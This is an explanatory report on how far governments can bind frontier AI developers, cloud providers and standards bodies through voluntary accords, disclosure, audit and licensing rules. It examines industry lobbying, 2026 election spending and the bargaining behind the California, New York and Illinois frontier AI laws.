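# How far governments can bind frontier AI developers, cloud providers and standards bodies when industry helps shape the rules

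## What does it mean for a state to bind an AI company, a cloud provider or a standards body?

Governments that want to steer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly have to work through private organisations, and three kinds matter most. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose models. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents out the computing power in its data centres, including the chips that train and run those models. A standards body writes technical specifications, such as how to measure a system's accuracy or what a risk-management process has to contain. Most standards bodies are private, and volunteers from companies do much of the drafting.

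A state binds one of these organisations when it gets the organisation to do something it would not otherwise have done. Passing a law does not guarantee this, and governments sometimes achieve it without one.

### What each organisation controls

Developers decide what goes into a model, what it refuses to do and when it goes on sale, which is why *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, argues for regulating them directly. They know more about their models than the businesses that use them, and they can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which a customer cannot. Regulating developers is compatible with regulating uses of AI, though opponents usually argue that governments should do only the second. A hospital, for example, can be responsible for how it uses a model even though it cannot retrain it. There are also few frontier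 developers to monitor. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a handful of companies could carry out a frontier training run in mid-2025, and each did so once or twice a year.

Cloud providers control access to the computers used to train and run AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Heim and colleagues that a provider could do four jobs for a government: secure the hardware, keep records of who uses it, verify what customers claim, and enforce rules by cutting customers off. The approach is modelled on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check identities on the state's behalf. An objection in the same literature is that capable open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run on far more computers than a few large clouds own. This weakens control over the use of models more than control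 over their training, which still takes a very large cluster of chips.

Standards bodies decide what vague legal words mean in practice. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and leaves the detail to a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most of the committee's members come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or do not know that they can.

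### How they depend on one another

Google trains its models on its own machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 shows that its computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing commits Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic owes Amazon the full sum even if it leaves the capacity idle, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

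Money also flows from cloud providers to AI developers. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic and Google one of at least 6.6%, according to Bloomberg calculations in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales of Claude, Anthropic's model, through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The filing calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and supplies much of its computing, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%*. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon.

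Investment of this kind can give the investor influence as well as returns. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, obtained non-public documents on three such partnerships. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes consultation, control and exclusivity rights of varying strength, and clauses that require the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The evidence runs only to September 2024, and the terms differ from deal to deal. Amazon, for instance, has non-voting shares in Anthropic and no seat on its board.

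A government that imposes conditions on a cloud provider can also constrain the developers who rent from it, because moving to another provider is slow and expensive. But the government would then be asking Amazon to police a customer in which Amazon owns shares and from which it expects $110 billion. Employees of developers and cloud providers also sit on standards committees, where they help write the specifications that their own employers will follow.

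### Some legal vocabulary

In the United States, a legislature can pass a statute that puts duties on private companies and sets penalties for breaching them. An executive order from the president chiefly instructs federal agencies. It can bind a company only through powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. A later president can revoke it, as happened in January 2025 to Executive Order 14110, which directed federal work on AI safety and security (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Executive Order 14409, of 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, but does not require them to (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Its section on frontier models includes a statement that nothing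 in it authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and many of the binding rules come from the states. Where a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Congress can also deliberately displace state rules, which lawyers call preemption. A federal "ceiling" bars states from adopting stricter rules, while a "floor" bars only weaker ones.

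The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a further vote in national parliaments. National authorities enforce most of its rules on high-risk systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission normally begins with a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, and can end by imposing a fine. Gardhouse and colleagues cite legal scholarship that says the Commission can compel with penalties but needs national authorities for physical coercion, such as entering premises against the owner's will.

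A technical standard has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it. Otherwise, companies follow it because customers expect it or because it saves them trouble, and they may ignore it. A law can require companies to follow a named standard, or it can presume that companies following the standard comply with the law and let others prove compliance another way. The AI Act takes the second approach with its harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards organisations. If those organisations fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications". In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, maintains a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework would have legal consequences once a state statute referring to it took effect.

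### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The weakest instrument is a voluntary accord, in which companies make public promises. The White House announced one in September 2026 alongside a new executive order, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In early December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Because the accord is not legally enforceable, a company that misses those dates faces only embarrassment.

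A purchasing condition adds a financial incentive to a government's request, because the government buys only from companies that accept its terms. A company that dislikes the terms can give up the sale. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of using contracts for supervision. Contracts bind only companies that are willing to be bound, and a laboratory that faces a halt to years of work can withdraw or move the work elsewhere.

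A disclosure law requires a company to tell the government or the public certain things, whether or not it consents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sorts the usual proposals into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing physical and computer security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and handing over the results of safety tests.

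Under an audit duty, an outsider checks what the company discloses. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California's SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems, but does not oblige any developer to use one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe both laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

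Under a licensing regime, a company may not act until the state approves. In the 2025 proposal for domestic frontier regulation, only developers that submitted to oversight could train potentially dangerous frontier systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The AI Act requires no such licence, and providers mostly assess their own conformity before putting a product on the market. Several American bills would license auditors, not AI developers.

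An order to stop is the strongest instrument but also the narrowest, because it applies only to a named company and usually to a named product. Under the AI Act, authorities can seek to have a system or model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

This ranking is by legal force, which is an imperfect guide to practical effect. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors working more than a year before Illinois can require any. Duties also weaken in practice because regulators are often lenient with companies that follow their published guidance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that this leniency turns an apparently absolute duty into something closer to due diligence. Prabhakar and colleagues score legal force, monitoring and penalties separately for much the same reason, and they do not count a documented commitment as proof of compliance.

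### Five tests of whether a rule binds

1. A legal duty exists.
2. The state can observe whether the organisation meets it.
3. The state can impose a sanction if the organisation does not.
4. The state uses the sanction, or credibly threatens to.
5. The organisation does something it would otherwise not have done.

Many arrangements only let the state observe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted nine dedicated AI regulators and found that five, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but of these bodies only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

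Observation is itself difficult. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluations in which the developer largely controls what outsiders test, how long they have and what they may publish. A right to inspect helps only if the state employs people who understand what they are inspecting. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the European AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical posts at METR, a private evaluation organisation.

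The enforcement record can be misleading on the fourth test, because a regulator that has never fined anyone may have scared every company into complying or scared none of them. The fifth test requires a comparison with a world without the rule, so the evidence is always indirect. It would include internal plans that changed after a law passed, and differences between companies the law covers and similar companies just outside its scope.

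### An invented law

Suppose a state called Norland passes a statute on frontier developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish and follow a plan for testing the model for dangerous capabilities before release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. One company, Halden, is large enough to fall under the law.

The first test gives no trouble. The statute says who must do what, and a court can read it.

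The second works only in part. Anyone can check online whether Halden has published a plan. Halden's internal logs would show whether it ran the tests, but after complaints about trade secrets, Norland's legislature removed the clause that would have let officials read them.

Norland can impose a sanction, so the law passes the third test. But the amount, $1 million, is about eleven minutes of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic, which had sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

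In the law's second year, Halden publishes a plan four days after a release, within hours of a letter from the attorney general threatening to sue. The threat is therefore credible for late publication, but it is empty for skipped tests because nobody in Norland would find out about them.

The fifth test is whether the law changed what Halden does. Halden had been publishing testing plans for two years before the statute because its business customers asked for them. Its lobbyists offered the company's existing plan as a template, and the legislature adopted most of it. Halden still runs the same tests on the same schedule with the same people. Norland's officials can report full compliance, though the law's only effect was that Halden published one plan sooner than it might have.

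There is still a case for the law. If a rival began to release models faster and Halden's managers considered dropping the plan to keep up, the statute would hold them to it, and would then pass the fifth test on publication. The tests themselves would still depend on Halden's goodwill. Outsiders could not distinguish the year in which this happened from years in which the law made no difference, unless someone obtained the minutes of the meeting where the managers changed their minds.

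## How does organised industry influence AI rules?

Halden, the company in the Norland example, supplied the template for the law that regulated it. Real companies also help write the rules that apply to them, and outsiders often cannot tell whether this improves the rules, weakens them or makes no difference. Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when industry influence turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. They disagree about how common capture is and what would prove it.

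### Theories of business influence

The economist George Stigler argued that companies can offer politicians votes and money in exchange for subsidies or rules that keep out new competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his 1971 conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson also cites Mancur Olson's explanation of why the public does not outbid the companies. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms, but it costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that large developers will ask for regulation that burdens their smaller rivals more than it burdens them.

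Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars were diagnosing capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask analysts to say what the public interest required and to show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. Analysts must also show that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused it. Companies' support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because the companies may have been right, or officials may have reached the same view on their own. Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken or block rules, whereas in George Stigler's theory they seek rules that shut out competitors.

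Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers generally got the rules they wanted while voters paid no attention. Politicians gain little by mastering an issue that nobody votes on, so they defer to people who already understand it, most of whom work for the companies. Once voters care, politicians can gain by opposing business, and the companies' expertise counts for less.

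Companies can also influence rules without lobbying, and this kind of influence would not appear in lobbying records. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on private firms for jobs and investment, so officials avoid measures that might drive firms away, even if no firm has complained. Political scientists call this structural power. In a possible example, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies.

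### What researchers have found in AI policy

Most studies of AI policy list the channels of influence, which is easier than measuring their effects. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Some described academic capture, in which company money shapes the research that officials read. The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed people believe is happening, but they cannot show how often these efforts succeed.

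Agenda-setting is hard to prove, as a European case shows. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts to advise it on trustworthy AI. Of its 56 members, 37 represented the technology industry, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that campaigns against corporate power. The AI Act that followed treats AI as a matter of product safety and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, an approach that suits companies. SOMO attributes this to the make-up of the group. But the EU had regulated toys and machinery in the same way for decades, so the Commission might have chosen this approach whoever advised it.

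Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political contributions and the "revolving door" between public office and company jobs, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two people coded each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

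The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Birhane and colleagues took 25 from a collection they had assembled because the articles were about capture, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. The researchers say they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs. Their list is also wider than Carpenter and Moss would accept, since it includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing law, and a company can ignore a privacy statute without influencing any rules.

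### Comparing what companies asked for with what they got

Comparing companies' requests with the resulting text is a closer test of their influence. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, apparently to protect themselves in court. Counting how often a rule mentions Google would therefore overestimate Google's influence.

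Other research on rulemaking is mixed. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while studies that use computers to analyse large numbers of comments find weak associations at best. *DOCKET* (2026), which used language models to classify agencies' replies to comments, found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. An agency's agreement may not reflect the commenter's power, since some comments simply point out mistakes.

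*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares lobbying papers with the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen several digital laws, including the AI Act. According to The Good Lobby (2026), seven of the eight changes examined closely matched the positions of large technology companies. In one very close match, DigitalEurope, a trade association to which all the largest American technology companies belong, asked the Commission to clarify that data with the names replaced by codes is not personal data if the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission proposed roughly that.

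Other parts of the Commission's proposal are less close to what technology companies requested. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse requests that "abuse" the right of access, as the German government had lobbied for. The campaign groups themselves say that insurers seem to have influenced the proposal on automated decisions more than technology companies did. The comparison also covers only the Commission's proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states could still amend.

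Even a perfect match would not answer Carpenter and Moss's question about causes, because many others were asking for similar things. Internal documents are better evidence. The same campaign groups quote a court document in which Google said that, working with other companies, "we have been successful in slowing down and delaying" an earlier EU privacy bill. This shows that Google intended to delay the bill and believed it had succeeded, although lobbyists have a reason to tell their employers that lobbying works.

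### The case for listening to companies

Officials may adopt a company's suggestion because it is good. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Dickinson cites scholarship arguing that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies comprehensively and so have to ask the industry. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

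Businesses cite fewer sources than other organisations when they comment on federal AI policy, which suggests that any influence they have doesn't come from the evidence in their comments. Tran and colleagues checked 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and consultations about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each one cited. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of this work to their associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by overwhelming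 them with technical information.

Counting citations, however, misses the information that only companies have. A developer can describe internal safety test results or the cost of a security measure without citing anything, and can do so in private. Officials find this information the hardest to check, even though they need it most. They can compel companies to disclose it, if they have the power, or ask a competitor, which may have reasons to contradict the first company's account.

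### Lobbying budgets

US law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying. Meta reported $26.29 million for 2025, more than any other company, while Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Companies that only make AI spend much less, but their budgets are growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending almost doubled to $1.02 million, and that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

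These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including tax and child safety. For AI alone, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

Large technology companies spend €73 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, nearly 60% more than in 2020 and more than banks spend, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026). The article puts Meta's spending at €10 million and Amazon's at €9 million. A separate report on the digital industry alone, published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in October 2025, put Microsoft's at €7 million (Euronews, 2025) and Google's at €4.5 million (AppleInsider).

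Companies with large budgets have not always got the outcome they wanted. The biggest technology companies fought two European laws of 2022, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, but both passed. SOMO argues that the companies still won concessions. For instance, legislators dropped a full ban on advertising that tracks people across the internet, and abandoned the option of breaking up companies as a penalty under the Digital Markets Act.

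### The election spending of 2026

Two rival networks of political committees spent much larger sums on the November 2026 US midterm elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI in place of state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

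NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races undecided at the time of the count. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Their most expensive clash was a June Democratic primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

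Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First (85% of candidates against 59%), but this does not show that it was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It lost most of the competitive races it entered, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. These races included one for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counts $4.8 million of spending by a closely linked committee on the Republican, Darline Graham. The Manhattan primary is also hard to interpret. Bores lost even though the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the other, but he might have lost by more without that money, or won if neither side had spent anything.

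Winning candidates may also fail to deliver their side of the exchange Stigler described, in which an industry supports politicians in return for favourable rules. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Spending can understate influence too. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future had set out to intimidate legislators into leaving AI regulation alone. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was, the network gets what it wanted without spending anything in that legislator's district. A company may also spend more because it is losing and worried. A given sum goes further for opponents of legislation than for supporters, because supporters have to get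 a bill through the House, the Senate and the White House, while opponents need to stop it at only one of them.

### A divided industry

Industry did not have a single position in the election, since Anthropic funded one side and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the other. OpenAI was also divided internally, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of the company's employees objected. OpenAI also lobbies for some public oversight. Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in Germany's official lobbying register, records that the company wants Germany to set up an AI safety institute.

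Much of the dispute is over which level of government should regulate AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the main disagreement is whether Congress should adopt a national system that overrides state laws. A company can sincerely support federal regulation and still gain a great deal if a weak federal law replaces strong state ones.

Some developers and investors who favour open-weight models see other companies' calls for mandatory rules as self-interested. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Dickinson argues more generally that laws written for a new technology tend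 to entrench the companies already selling it.

One objection to licensing is that the paperwork costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google, and the start-up has less revenue to pay for it. Lawmakers can largely meet this objection by exempting developers below a high threshold of computing power or revenue. The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. A developer that has published its model's files cannot monitor who uses them or take them back, so a licence that required either would amount to a ban on open-weight models, however large the developer.

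The critics also have commercial interests. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, and Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups that would prefer not to need a licence. Because both sides have commercial motives, those motives cannot show which side is right. Experience cannot settle the argument either, because neither the United States nor the EU has adopted such a licence.

So far, large companies have mostly tried to weaken rules, which fits Carpenter's corrosive capture better than Stigler's theory. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flew to Europe to meet senior politicians. According to SOMO, the lobbying turned France, Germany and Italy against strict binding rules for general-purpose models. France also had its own developer, Mistral, to protect. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, a former French minister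 for digital affairs, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Structural power and ordinary lobbying could each explain the French position, and the negotiations do not show which mattered more.

### The midterms as a test of public attention

Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will lose influence over AI rules as voters start to care about those rules. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres (The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

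The best evidence for the theory is that, before the vote, politicians and donors with money or careers at stake behaved as though an association with the AI industry had become a liability. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. He still lost the election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, where few people vote, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group in October.

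The election results are weaker evidence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and Republicans would probably have lost some in 2026 even if AI had not been an issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. The August survey of 1,000 adults described in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres at the time, so some of their supporters may have adopted the candidates' view.

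What voters were paying attention to also matters. In the same survey, 28% of opponents of data centres cited the environment as a reason, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general. A voter who is angry about water use or an electricity bill has no particular reason to follow a dispute over how a statute should define a safety incident. Culpepper's theory applies to each issue separately, so it is consistent with companies losing badly on where they may build while keeping most of their influence over the technical rules for models.

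Even on data centres, companies keep some structural power because they can build elsewhere. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect some projects to move to other states. Moving abroad may be harder, because days after the election President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

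Lawmakers have begun to turn to rules for models. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier developers, so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many other proposals, including a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory shutdown mechanism. The new Congress will not meet until January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump can veto any that pass.

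## What did bargaining change in US state laws on frontier AI?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers since September 2025. Legislatures publish successive drafts of their bills, so anyone can see which duties lawmakers added or removed. It is harder to find out who asked for each change, because sponsors, governors and lobbyists do much of their bargaining in private.

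### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to write a safety plan before training, install a means of shutting the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and put duties on companies that rent out computing power for training, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing on Wiener's next bill.

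In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to lawmakers asking them to amend the bill so that the state would penalise developers after a catastrophe, not for inadequate precautions beforehand. It also opposed a proposed new agency. In August lawmakers dropped the agency and mostly limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent, although the attorney general could still ask a court to halt a dangerous activity. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the amendments met Anthropic's core concerns, though not all its requests. The written request, the matching changes and Wiener's explanation are unusually good evidence that a company altered a bill. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it.

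Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection cannot have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later also singles out the largest developers.

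### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Under the law, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework. It also has no ban on dangerous releases, no shutdown requirement and no duties for cloud providers.

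Lawmakers had weakened SB 53 further on 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's vote, lists 13 changes. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, but would send the state confidential summaries instead.

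Anthropic supported the amended bill and told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. This counts against the law on the fifth test, whether a rule changes behaviour. Anthropic argued, however, that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes.

Eight trade and business groups opposed SB 53. After the September amendments, three of them, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked in a joint letter for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, less frequent reports on internal models, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small companies could build dangerous models too. The bill did not change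 again before it passed, so they got none of this.

The groups had thanked Wiener for the earlier amendments, so they may have won more amendments before 5 September. But the legislature's list does not show who requested each change. The audit duty could have been removed because of industry lobbying, pressure from Governor Newsom or Wiener's own judgement about what Newsom would sign.

### New York's RAISE Act

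The first draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators dropped both provisions before passing the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsor, Alex Bores, said that state labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

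A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second one amending it. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to replace the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, with minimal changes. After a stand-off, legislators won back several provisions. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

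City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the legislators recovered. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers, will oversee the law and can add reporting requirements.

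The bill's coverage also changed. The legislature's version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The final law reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with billions in investment but little revenue escapes most of them. It also leaves out "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this exempted Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way. MultiState, however, considers that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

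Officials also lost access to information. The legislature's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have let the attorney general read a company's safety plan with almost no redactions and made the company record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains neither clause, although the new office could restore some of this access through its own rules. The legislature of the fictional state of Norland made a similar cut.

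### Illinois's SB 315 and Connecticut's SB 5

Illinois passed an audit requirement in 2026. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen had first sponsored a stricter, Anthropic-backed bill that also required companies to protect children who use chatbots. She switched to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" emerged in negotiations, as Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*. SB 315 dropped the child-protection duties but kept yearly independent audits.

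The industry split over SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in the state capital and endorsed the bill. The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They argued that an audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. One industry representative complained that audits broke an understanding that three states would adopt the same framework.

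Lawmakers addressed some of these objections but kept the audit. They postponed its start from 2027 to 2028 and added protections for trade secrets. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. His objection led to a stronger rule, with later amendments requiring auditors to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer.

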